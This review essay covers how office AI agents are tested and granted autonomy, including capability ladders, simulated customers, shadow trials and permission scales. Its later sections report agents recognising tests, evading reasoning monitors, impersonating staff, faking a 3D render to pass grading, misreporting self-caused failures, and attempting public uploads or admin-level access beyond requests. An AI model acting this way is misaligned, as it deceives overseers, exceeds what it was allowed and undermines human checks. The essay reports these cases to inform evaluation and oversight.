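If the tester knows how far each run got, they can divide the failures at each level by the number of runs that reached it. Out of 1,000 runs, the weak agent fails 400 at level 1, or 40%. It fails 240 of the remaining 600 at level 2, which is also 40%. The rate is the same at every higher level, so the apparent order disappears.

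The calculation doesn't explain everything Ritchie and colleagues report, though. If all the skills were equally hard, the top level would never have more failures than the bottom one, however good the agent was. An agent that completed 61% of its tasks would have about 34% of its failures at levels 4 and 5 combined, but Ritchie and colleagues say the strongest models failed mostly at those levels. If a count of failures at each level confirmed this, it would be evidence that groundedness and common sense were harder than the other skills in these tasks.

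A concentration of failures at the higher levels wouldn't be evidence that the skills depend on each other. If an agent had success rates of 98%, 97%, 95%, 90% and 80% on the five skills, and no skill affected any other, about 72% of its failures would still fall at levels 4 and 5 because those are its weakest skills.

Agents also don't use the skills in the order of the levels during real runs. An agent has to work out what a customer means before it makes its first tool call, which GPT-5 failed to do with Sarah Kim. If every job began with a difficult message, the same rule for assigning failures to levels would make common sense look like the weak agent's main problem. Ritchie and colleagues don't state how they assign a failure when a run contains several mistakes, but a tester who sorts failures by level should write that rule down.

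### What Surge AI has shown so far

The January paper says that failures cluster predictably by level, but it gives no counts to show this and doesn't report how often two reviewers chose the same level. It also argues that common sense is the more persistent problem because newer models kept failing common-sense tasks, but it gives no failure rate on those tasks for older or newer models.

Some of the published examples avoid the first-failure problem, but there are too few of them to show how the levels relate across many agents. In the Vortex Labs task, Claude and the three models that gave up had all reached the same empty search, so no earlier mistake explains why they gave up and Claude didn't. Similarly, GPT-5 had every relevant ticket when it overlooked the return.

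Surge AI returned to the subject in June 2026, when Mehta, Panavas and colleagues wrote that rubric-level analysis of Corecraft supports the hierarchy. Their discussion covers the same 150 tasks and repeats several of the same examples, again without counts, so it adds little independent support.

They usefully observe that rubric criteria can target failures at different levels. A rubric's author could label one criterion "tool use" and another "common sense", and the tester could then count every failed criterion instead of assigning each failed run to a single level. This would reduce the first-failure problem but not remove it, because an agent that never found the tickets would still fail the criterion about judging them.

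The most modest version of the claim is that sorting failures into five groups helps developers choose better repairs. This version needs the least evidence because it doesn't depend on the order of the groups.

### The failures that people report in public

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts agent failures by the capability involved, using 397 descriptions from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. Actuation, which means carrying out actions such as tool calls and commands, accounted for 65.5% of the GitHub records but only 17.4% of those from the literature. Reasoning accounted for 10.8% on GitHub and 27.7% in the literature. The GitHub figures seem to count against the idea that agents in use have mostly mastered tool use, because if they had, one might expect reports of their failures to be mainly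 about judgement.

This doesn't prove that agents in practice are stuck at level 1. Most of the GitHub action failures happened while the agent was carrying out its plan, but in 61% of those 771 cases the agent wasn't at fault. Often an outside service had changed or stopped working. The other 39% are about 300 cases, or a quarter of all the GitHub records.

The way the records were gathered also favours this kind of failure. Li and colleagues searched GitHub for words such as "error", "timeout", "crash" and "wrong tool", which people use when something visibly breaks. A shop whose agent misreads a customer's message sees no error and has little reason to post about it on a programming site. Researchers are biased too, since they tend to write about the problems they set out to study. Most of the searches ended in mid-2025, so few of the records can involve recent models.

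The contrast held up when Li and colleagues allowed for several records coming from the same project. Two people independently labelled 150 of the GitHub failures and agreed fairly well on the capability, with a kappa of 0.67. But Li and colleagues warn that the percentages don't measure how common each failure is among agents in use, and can't say how much of the contrast comes from reporting habits.

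The records can't be used to test an order of difficulty, because each one describes a single failure of a single system and doesn't show what else that system could do. Li and colleagues arrange the failures differently, on a grid with the stage of the work along one side and the capability along the other. Reasoning, for example, can fail when the agent interprets the request, plans, or writes up the result. A bad inference during planning goes on the grid as a reasoning failure at the planning stage, so no one has to decide whether it belongs at level 2 or level 5 of a ladder.

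### Training all the levels at once

Mehta and colleagues describe no separate stages for different skills in their Corecraft training experiment. The reward gave equal weight to rubric criteria that depended on a correct search and those that depended on a sensible inference. GLM 4.6 still improved from 25.37% to 36.76% on new Corecraft tasks.

The outside tests give a rough idea of whether low and high skills improved together:

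| Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single tool calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Retail customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Long jobs across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The training that improved the model at long jobs also halved its error rate on the test of several tool calls at once, from 9% to 4.5%. The model became more consistent too, completing 17.6% of long jobs in all three runs, up from 9.3%. So a developer can make progress without finishing one level before working on the next.

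This doesn't refute the order of dependence. GLM 4.6 already handled more than nine in ten of the simple tool calls before training began, which fits the view that tool use must come first. The experiment also had no group trained in stages, so it can't show whether staged training would have worked better or worse. Mehta and colleagues list comparisons with simplified versions of Corecraft as future work, but testing staged training would need a separate comparison.

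The training method may also have created an order by itself. Tasks far beyond the model's reach have little effect on training until the model improves, because all its attempts at them score the same. But this orders the training by difficulty rather than by capability, since an easy task can require common sense while a hard one requires only tools.

In *AgentOmnia* (2026), Huawei Cloud's post-training team ordered training by difficulty. When every attempt at a task failed, the training program gave the model the beginning of a correct solution to continue from, initially about a fifth of it. The program lengthened this head start if the attempts kept failing and shortened it as the model improved. The team also tried one round of extra training on the most frequent and serious failures, which brought modest gains. Neither method requires skills to be learned in a particular order. The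 second targets whatever is failing most, which could be tool use for one model and planning for another.

### A ladder or a profile

The main alternative to a ladder is a profile, which gives an agent a separate score for each capability. A ladder would place agents C and D from the invented table on the same rung, or have no rung for D. A profile would show that C needs help with staying grounded and D with changing course.

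AgentOmnia divides an agent's work into ten capabilities:

- task understanding
- information gathering
- planning and decision making
- state management
- tool use
- code
- data analysis
- office documents
- collaboration with people
- reliability and safety

Each task is labeled with every capability it needs. After training, the model completed 37.11% of the 644 hard tasks in the team's own test, up from 9.16%, and its score rose by 25 to 37 points on each of the ten capabilities.

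The scoring guarantees part of this pattern, which makes it weaker than it looks as evidence that capabilities develop side by side. Each capability score is the success rate on a group of tasks, and the groups overlap. A procurement task, for example, may be labelled for planning, tool use and state management. If the model used to fail it because of a badly filled-in tool call and now passes, all three scores go up, although only its tool use has improved.

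The companion paper, *OmniaBench* (2026), reports that models with similar overall scores can have markedly different capability profiles. This counts against a strict ordering, because on a perfect Guttman scale two agents with the same total must have passed the same tests. The evidence is weaker, though, because the labels overlap and the ten capabilities aren't Surge AI's five levels.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tried harder to separate the capabilities. They started with 18, including working memory and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people think). Two language models rated nearly 20,000 existing test questions on how much of each capability they demanded. The researchers dropped two capabilities because the two models' ratings didn't agree, and merged the other 16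 into eight because the same questions tended to demand several at once. They used each AI system's right and wrong answers to estimate how demanding a question it could handle on each of the eight.

The six Google and OpenAI models tested had very similar profiles. All were strong on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak on planning actions and reasoning about objects. This suggests that models share the same strong and weak points, which could support the idea of a common order of difficulty, but not the order Surge AI proposes. Surge AI puts planning on the second rung of its ladder, whereas it was among these models' weakest abilities.

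The two results may not conflict. Prunty and colleagues tested base models on written questions, without tools or a scaffold, so their "planning" is very different from looking up a product ID before searching the orders. They also defined the levels of demand separately for each capability and don't assume that a high demand on memory is as hard as a high demand on planning. The low planning scores may partly reflect how they defined the levels for planning. Any claim that common sense is harder than tool use has the same problem.

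A profile is harder to use than a ladder because someone has to decide how the scores combine. Suppose two skills matter equally for a job. One agent scores 9 and 1 on them, and another scores 4 and 4:

| How the scores combine | Agent with 9 and 1 | Agent with 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, (a + b) ÷ 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Geometric mean, √(a × b) | 3 | 4 |
| Weakest skill only | 1 | 4 |

With an ordinary average, a strength makes up for a weakness, so the lopsided agent ranks higher. The balanced agent ranks higher under the other two methods. Prunty and colleagues use a weighted geometric mean, with weights based on what 410 employees considered important in their work. They say the choice of method is up to the user, because they can't tell from their data which one best predicts success at work.

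Most office tasks are probably closer to the weakest-skill method, because excellent judgement doesn't help if the agent never enters the refund. Agents can sometimes compensate, as Claude did when it recovered from an invented email address by trying another search. A scaffold can also supply a missing skill. Prunty and colleagues give the example of a program that tracks things in the background so the model doesn't have to remember them. If software can replace a lower skill, the model doesn't need to master that skill before its higher ones become useful.

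The detailed profiles made little difference to the choice of model. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable for all 18 kinds of work activity, and the order of the others changed only slightly. A manager choosing among the six models could have used a single overall score. The profiles are more useful for deciding what to repair, or which parts of a job to keep with people.

### An experiment that would decide

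The obvious way to test the order of difficulty is to give every agent, weak or strong, a direct test of each skill. To isolate a skill, the tester supplies everything else that the task needs. In a shop like Corecraft, the tests could look like this:

| Skill | What the tester supplies | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The right tool and the facts to enter | Fill in the call and read the result |
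| Planning | Working tools, and a program that carries out each step the agent names | Choose the steps and their order |
| Adaptability | A sensible plan whose second search comes back empty | Notice the problem and find another way |
| Groundedness | All the records, already retrieved, and today's date | Report them without adding or changing a fact |
| Common sense | The text of the tickets, with no tools | Decide which customers want to return something |

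The isolation won't be perfect, since an agent needs some common sense to notice that an empty result is suspicious. But a model that can't search for tickets would at least get the chance to judge them.

The tester should also match the difficulty of the tests across skills. One way is to have human clerks try the tasks first, then include for every skill some tasks that nearly all the clerks get right and some that only about two-thirds get right. Otherwise, an author could make any skill look like the top level by writing harder tasks for it.

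With 100 tasks per skill, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Dividing Ritchie and colleagues' 150 tasks among the five skills would leave 30 each and a margin of about 14 points, too wide to separate skills with similar scores. The experiment would also need a few dozen agents from different developers, because five sizes of the same model would probably have similar strengths and weaknesses. The researchers would have to commit to Surge AI's order before seeing the results. Five skills can be arranged in 120 ways, so anyone who looks for the best-fitting order afterwards is likely to find one that looks convincing.

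The order of difficulty would have real support if weak agents did badly on the isolated common-sense tasks and reversals were much rarer than expected by chance. If weak agents did almost as well as strong ones on those tasks, the pattern in the failed runs would mostly be a result of where the runs stopped.

To test whether one skill depends on another, researchers need to change one skill and leave the rest alone. They could train one copy of a model on tool use alone, a second on common sense alone, and a third on tool use followed by common sense. If common sense depends on tool use, the second copy should improve much less on the common-sense tests than the third. If both improve equally, a model can learn common sense without first learning tool use, even though it will need both to finish a job.

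To test whether capabilities should be trained in order, a developer could train several copies of the same model on the same tasks with the same amount of computing. One group would go from low levels to high, another from high to low, and a third in random order, while a fourth would always practise whatever it failed most. Each group needs several repeats because identical training runs can end differently. Unless the low-to-high group beat the random group on new, complete tasks, developers would have little reason to train in that order.

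A company can't train dozens of models, but it can run a small test with the records it saved. Suppose ten of the accounts assistant's failures are attributed to tool use. The tester restores each run to the point just before the bad call, corrects the call by hand and lets the assistant continue. If the assistant's other four skills each work 90% of the time, six or seven of the ten runs should succeed, because 0.9⁴ is about 66%. If only one or two do, the assistant has other weaknesses that the tool failures masked, and better tool descriptions alone won't make it fit for the job.

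## Checking the simulation against real work

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time in a simulated company won't necessarily do so in a real one. As a forecast, the simulated score can get an agent's real success rate wrong, which misleads a company deciding whether to use an agent at all. Simulated scores can also rank agents in the wrong order, which misleads a company choosing between two. *APEX-Agents* describes a "large sim-to-real gap" in existing agent tests, though real performance can be higher or lower than the simulated score.

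### Simulated customers are too helpful

The clearest evidence of a gap concerns simulated people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with a person in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the customer service test. They told each of 451 recruits what the customer wanted and had them chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

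The transcripts suggest why. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, while customers simulated by GPT-4o did so in 1%. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, whereas a simulated customer tends to give the full name, email address, order number and date at once, so the agent doesn't have to ask for them. People also complained more, but simulated customers more often stayed polite and suggested another way to solve the problem.

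A stronger model doesn't reliably simulate customers more realistically, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Better instructions may not help either. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people. When they told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

A tester can't just subtract 14 points from a simulated score. The 77.8% comes from the top of a list of 31 simulators, so the usual gap is smaller, and it will differ between jobs. The people in the experiment were also acting, and a customer who is really about to lose $400 may be less patient than someone paid to play one.

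People disagreed with τ-bench's automatic grader too. They thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the grader failed, and had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those the grader passed. The grader may be right in some of these cases, since customers can't see the shop's records. But a customer who thinks nothing has happened will write again, even if the records are correct.

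### Other reasons a score may be too high

The model may have practised in similar simulated companies, as GLM 4.6 did in Corecraft. Test builders try to prevent this by keeping tasks private. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) published only about 150 of the 1,490 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of professional work from UC Berkeley, and plan to replace the public ones regularly. A company can avoid the problem more easily by testing the agent on its own closed cases, which were never public. If the agent does much worse on these than on similar cases in a public test, practice may explain the gap, but the company's cases may also be harder.

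A simulation also contains only what its builder thought to include. An experienced accounts clerk may know that one supplier always sends its December bill twice, though nobody has written it down. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that many automatically generated tests capture only simplified fragments of real work, while tasks written by people, such as those in TheAgentCompany, often cover a wider range of subjects and skills. Even carefully written tasks leave things out. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of professional work and concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

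Simulated mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. Its developers may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or somebody loses money. A simulation grades such work the same day, against the result the task's author expected. Every run also starts from clean records, so the agent never has to deal with the effects of its earlier mistakes, such as a supplier it offended the week before.

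Finally, the model may recognise that it is in a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). A simulated company contains many clues, such as invented brands and colleagues who reply within seconds. An agent that notices them might be more careful than it would be at work, or less careful because no real customer can lose money. The finding doesn't show which is more likely in office work, or how much it would change a score.

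Testers can search the trajectories for remarks about being in a test and compare the runs that contain them with the rest. This is a weak check, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Giving the agent real cases removes most of the clues that it is being tested.

### Reasons a score may be too low

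A poor scaffold can lower a good model's score. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.4 completed 20.5% of the public tasks in a scaffold called OpenClaw and 7.2% in OpenAI's own Codex. A company that had tried only Codex might have rejected a model that could complete almost three times as many tasks in OpenClaw. Differences this large are not typical. Sun and colleagues found that, among well-built systems, the choice of model affected scores about three times as much as the choice of scaffold.

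An agent may fail because the brief is unfair or because it has nobody to ask, as in the Sarah Kim task. To find out how much this matters, the tester can take a sample of failed runs in which the request was unclear, restore the records, and let the agent try again with a person available who answers only what the agent asks. If most of the runs now succeed, the original score mainly reflected the lack of anyone to ask.

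### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has tested agents on work that its staff do regularly. In the first test, described in *How close is AI to taking my job* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three of his own tasks, and they failed all three.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger trial in *We tried to automate Epoch*, published in October. They graded six models on five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

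Epoch would have rejected or revised the output from every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it, so the 65% doesn't mean that agents can do two-thirds of the work. It may come mostly from the easier criteria. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow. Agents generally did better when the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis.

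Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step. Removing tasks once an agent can do them keeps the average score down, so it understates how much of Epoch's work AI can help with. In a follow-up on 17 November, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

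The trial avoids several weaknesses of a simulation because its tasks, context and the people judging the work are all real. But it covers only one research organisation, whose work is unusually open-ended; an accounts department, for example, has more tasks like the basic chart.

### Tests made from finished professional projects

Few companies publish trials like Epoch's. The next best evidence comes from projects that professionals have already completed, which researchers turn into tests.

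For Agents' Last Exam, more than 250 specialists in 55 fields contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The agent gets the files and a computer with the professional software, and code usually compares its work with the specialist's. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported that the best system had completed 26.2% of the assignments. In the current version of the paper, the figure is 24.0%, for GPT-5.5 in Codex, which completed 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest group and none of the 38 hardest.

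Newer models score much higher. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9% of the tasks and averaged 77.4% with partial credit. This version has a different set of 122 tasks, so the increase may not come entirely from better models.

Sun and colleagues also found that in about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, often by writing a quick script where a specialist would have used dedicated software. A simulated company that supplies one suitable tool for each step would hide this weakness.

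Two other tests, both from October 2025, gave very different results for the same generation of models. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, graders judged the work of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as a professional's in 47% of cases. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay. The best agent produced acceptable work in 2.5% of them.

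Windfall Trust points to the briefs as one reason the two tests' results differ. GDPval's tasks come with detailed instructions, while the Remote Labor Index uses descriptions written by real clients, which leave out a lot. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index also involve video, architecture or 3D models, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. Both tests use realistic professional work, but a manager who had read only one of the papers would have formed a badly wrong idea of what agents could do in an office.

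GDPval's 47% is more than a year old and is weak evidence about current models. The Remote Labor Index has newer results. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates this update to July and puts Fable 5 at 16.1%. With 240 projects, the margin of error is almost 5 points, so the difference between the two Fable 5 figures is unimportant.

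Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5%, because the set-up also changed. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the earliest agents had a budget of $30 per project. The newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, plus up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the agent doing the project revised it. The old set-up probably understated what agents could do.

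In the same update, the Center for AI Safety tuned a model judge until its overall pass rate on four older models matched that of human graders, then tried it on two new models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%. In one project, a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake the picture of its crude 3D model, and a grader had to open the 3D file to notice. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for choosing between agents even when it passes far too much of their work.

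The agents' success rate was no lower on projects that took people longer, so a company can't assume that its shortest jobs are the safest to give to agents.

### How companies were using agents in 2025

Pan and colleagues studied agents already in use by interviewing 20 teams and surveying 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in regular use or a pilot. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent ran before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on people to check the work.

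The survey ran from July to October 2025, before any of today's leading models existed, so companies may now allow their agents longer runs. It also reached people mostly through events and professional networks connected with the researchers. The companies chose the ten-step limit to keep the work reliable, not because agents were unable to continue.

The survey matters for simulations because an agent whose work a person checks every few steps has a different job from one that works alone all day. If a manager will approve every payment, the simulated company needs a manager who approves payments and sometimes misses a mistake. Otherwise, the score measures how the agent performs under an arrangement the real company doesn't plan to use.

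Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, and 15 had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers for testing their agents. Those 15 relied on user feedback, monitoring, and experiments that gave different versions of the agent to different users. These methods can reveal problems that a simulation misses, but only after some real users have run into them.

### Running the agent alongside staff

A company can test the agent on real cases without exposing customers or suppliers to its mistakes. For four weeks, say, the accounts assistant gets every invoice at the same time as the staff and works through it to the end, but none of its actions takes effect. The staff do the real work and don't see the agent's decisions.

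The agent still needs records that it can change, because an agent that looks for its own entry and finds nothing may enter the invoice twice. The simplest solution is to copy the accounting records every morning and let the agent work in the copy. Copying them daily also keeps the agent's records in line with the staff's. If the agent kept the same copy all month, one decision that differed from the staff's on Monday could make Thursday's comparisons meaningless.

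The software has to send the agent's emails and payments to a holding folder, because instructing the agent to do so may not be enough. Epoch AI reported three incidents in October 2026 in which agents in someone else's evaluation probed Epoch's real website and impersonated staff.

If the agent asks a buyer about a missing order and gets no reply, the trial will understate the agent's ability. If its question is emailed to the buyer, the buyer may get the same question from both the agent and the staff, and start to treat both as a nuisance. A member of staff who isn't handling that invoice can instead read the agent's question and pass on what the buyer told the staff, but only if the agent's question asked for it. If the staff never asked the buyer that question, this person can ask it under their own name.

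After each case, a manager compares the two outcomes without knowing which came from the agent. When they differ, the manager should record whether the agent was wrong, the staff were wrong, or both outcomes were acceptable. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that most tests mainly measure whether the work gets done and how well. The company should also record the cost of each case and how long a person would need to check it, because an agent saves nothing if checking its work takes longer than doing the work by hand.

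The company then sets the results beside those from the simulation. In this invented example, a case counts if the manager would have accepted the agent's outcome:

| Kind of invoice | In the simulation | Alongside staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97 of 100 | 144 of 150 (96%) |
| Missing purchase order | 90 of 100 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Possible duplicate | 80 of 100 | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| All | 267 of 300 (89%) | 179 of 200 (89.5%) |

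The totals match almost exactly only because two errors cancel out. The simulation contained far more awkward invoices than a normal month, which lowered its total, and it made missing purchase orders too easy to handle, which raised it. With the real mix of invoices, it would have predicted about 94%. The 30-point gap on missing purchase orders is much too large to be due to chance, but the 5-point gap on possible duplicates could easily be, since there were only 20 of them that month.

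To find the cause, someone reads the 12 failures with missing orders. Suppose the simulated buyers always answered with an order number, while real buyers wrote things like "I think that was for the Leeds job". The builder rewrites the simulated replies to resemble the real ones and runs the simulation again. The score on missing orders should fall to about 60%. If it stays at 90%, vague replies weren't the cause and the builder has to keep looking. The same method works when the agent does better on real work than in the simulation. If it had done much better on the real duplicates, for example, the simulated accounting program might have lacked a search that the real one has.

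A corrected simulation will fit the cases the builder used to correct it. Zhou and colleagues recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulated customer and a separate set to evaluate it. For invoices, the company can correct the simulation with the first month's cases and compare it with the second month's. If the company tests two agents, it should also check whether the one that does better in the simulation does better on the real cases.

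A trial alongside staff can't replace the simulation, because some dangerous cases are too rare to rely on seeing in a trial. If the agent handles 200 invoices in a month and approves no fraudulent ones, there may have been none among them. Even if it made no serious mistakes of any kind on those 200, its true rate of serious mistakes could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%. The simulation can present fifty fraudulent invoices in an afternoon, and basing them on real fraud attempts from the company's files can make them more convincing.

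The company should repeat at least a short version of the trial when it changes the model. Pan and colleagues found that newer models could break an agent that had worked well, so some teams kept old models running alongside new ones.

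## Deciding how much the agent may do alone

After the trials, the company knows roughly what the agent can do, but it still has to decide how much to let the agent do alone. Companies already make such decisions about employees. A new clerk may be able to judge a $5,000 refund but still need a manager's signature to pay it. Suppose the fictitious computer shop now has an agent that handles refunds and wants to know which refunds it can leave to the agent.

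### Five roles for the person

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy by the role that remains for the person using it. The refund examples here are illustrations:

| Level | Person's role | How a refund might work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk handles the request and asks the agent to look up the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the work, and the clerk can take over at any time |
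| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the request and asks the clerk for advice, such as whether a scratch counts as damage |
| 4 | Approver | The agent decides on the refund and asks the clerk to approve the payment |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays the refund, and the clerk can only read the log or switch the agent off |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent contacts the clerk in both. The agent asks a consultant (level 3) an open question but gives an approver (level 4) a finished decision to accept or reject.

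Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request, could work at each of the five levels. A developer can make a strong agent ask before every step, or let a weaker one work alone on a simple, narrow job. This is convincing as an argument for restricting agents, because a company can always give an agent less freedom than it could handle. But giving an agent more freedom doesn't make it better at a task such as issuing refunds.

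They also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, with evidence that it never acts above a certain level. The body would run its own private tests, then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A buyer could learn from a level 4 certificate that the agent stops for approval, but not whether the refunds it proposes are correct.

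Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by testing it first without help, then with a person who approves its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reaches a chosen success rate. Suppose the refund agent completes 82% of tasks alone, 84% with approvals and 96% with advice. If the shop requires 95%, the agent is at level 3. The result helps the shop plan how many clerks it needs, but it measures how much help the agent needs, which depends on its capability. The shop should treat this level as an upper limit and can still choose a lower one.

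### Separate scales for capability and permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how ExxonMobil rates the two separately:

| Level | What the agent can do | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when someone calls it | Carry out a single task when someone calls it |
| 2 | Reason and help people decide | Give advice, which people act on |
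| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete a defined task | Act under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit the damage |
| 4 | Complete an open-ended job from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody supervising each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes | Make decisions under policies that people set in advance |

The reviewers rate the agent's capability first, which sets the highest level of permission they can consider. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they move down one level and ask again. If even level 1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

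One of ExxonMobil's agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It has level 4 capability but only level 3 permission, because a bad repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. Another agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act at level 3, but it only gives advice, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent answer and the company can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

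Zheng and colleagues say these cases demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no error or accident rates to support this. Their rule that permission can't exceed capability is also too simple for narrow jobs. A program that refunds the exact price when the warehouse scans a returned parcel needs little reasoning, yet it may be safer to run unsupervised than a more capable agent that negotiates with customers.

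### Evidence for each step up

Neither of these scales specifies how good an agent has to be before it gets more freedom. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher autonomy level, but they don't publish a separate mark for each level. In their software, an agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios can be deployed, one that passes 80% to 95% needs an authorised person's approval, and one below 80% can't be deployed.

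A single pass mark treats all failures alike. If the refund agent passes 288 of 300 scenarios, it scores 96% and gets approval, even if it sent the money to the wrong account in all 12 failures. Tuan and Sanyal list rules that an agent must never break, but their verdict depends only on the overall pass rate. The shop should also list failures that block approval regardless of the score.

Their pilot also fell well short of their own requirements. They want the scenarios used for certification to cover at least 95% of the relevant regulations, but their best method covered 48.3% of the 125 they listed. They call the pass marks illustrative, and no agent in the pilot reached 95%. Tuan founded the company that develops the software.

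Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, tie different kinds of evidence to different roles. They write about agents that analyse satellite images after disasters, where a confident but wrong map can send rescuers to the wrong place. They adapt Feng and colleagues' five roles and propose five stages of testing, which could also work for refunds:

| Stage | Disaster maps | A refund equivalent |
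|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Repeated tasks, some of which the images can't answer | Simulated requests, some with essential records missing |
| Replay | Past emergencies, with the images available at the time | Last year's requests, with the records as they stood then |
| Shadow | Live emergencies, with none of the agent's maps released | Live requests alongside staff |
| Supervised | Maps that go through the usual quality control | Refunds that a clerk approves |
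| Conditional | Minor tasks without approval | Small, ordinary refunds without approval |

An agent moves up one role after passing the corresponding stage and moves down if it later fails. The emergency services set the thresholds.

Angelidis and colleagues examined 12 studies of such agents. Only one repeated its runs, three included tasks that the agent should have declined, and none measured whether the agents' confidence matched their accuracy. They conclude that the evidence supports only the first two roles. Agents may be capable of more, but nobody has yet run the tests that would show it.

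The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends that an organisation record its decision in a written profile for each agent in each job. The profile covers the agent's purpose, setting, permissions and controls, the test evidence, any incidents and changes, and who signed off. It lists every action as permitted, conditional or prohibited, and names an approver for each action with serious consequences. For the refund agent, reading orders could be permitted, paying a partial refund conditional, and changing a customer's bank details prohibited. The agent starts with few permissions and gets more only after new evidence and a new signature.

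A company can also grant freedom skill by skill, as *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes. The refund agent might then pay refunds alone but still need approval to send replacement parts.

### What a capability level leaves out

Ritchie and colleagues suggest that a model proficient at adaptability and groundedness, levels 3 and 4 of their hierarchy, may be fit for supervised use. But the level describes the skills an agent has, and how much it may do alone also depends on how consistently it uses them. An agent that usually interprets customers correctly may still misread one in twenty. Consistency is one of the four parts of reliability, and a capability level doesn't establish any of them.

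The level also doesn't show whether the agent's reports are honest and accurate. If the agent tells the clerk that it has checked the delivery date when it hasn't, the clerk's approval is worth much less. False completion reports are a reason to withhold permission even from an agent that completes most of its tasks.

Capable agents can also go beyond what someone asked. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers described agents that stayed within their technical permissions but did more than the workers had requested. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two examples from inside the company. When Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. When someone asked it to set up read-only billing access, it chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked both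 actions. Ritchie and colleagues use the term "adaptability" for finding another route after a failure, so a higher capability level could make this problem worse.

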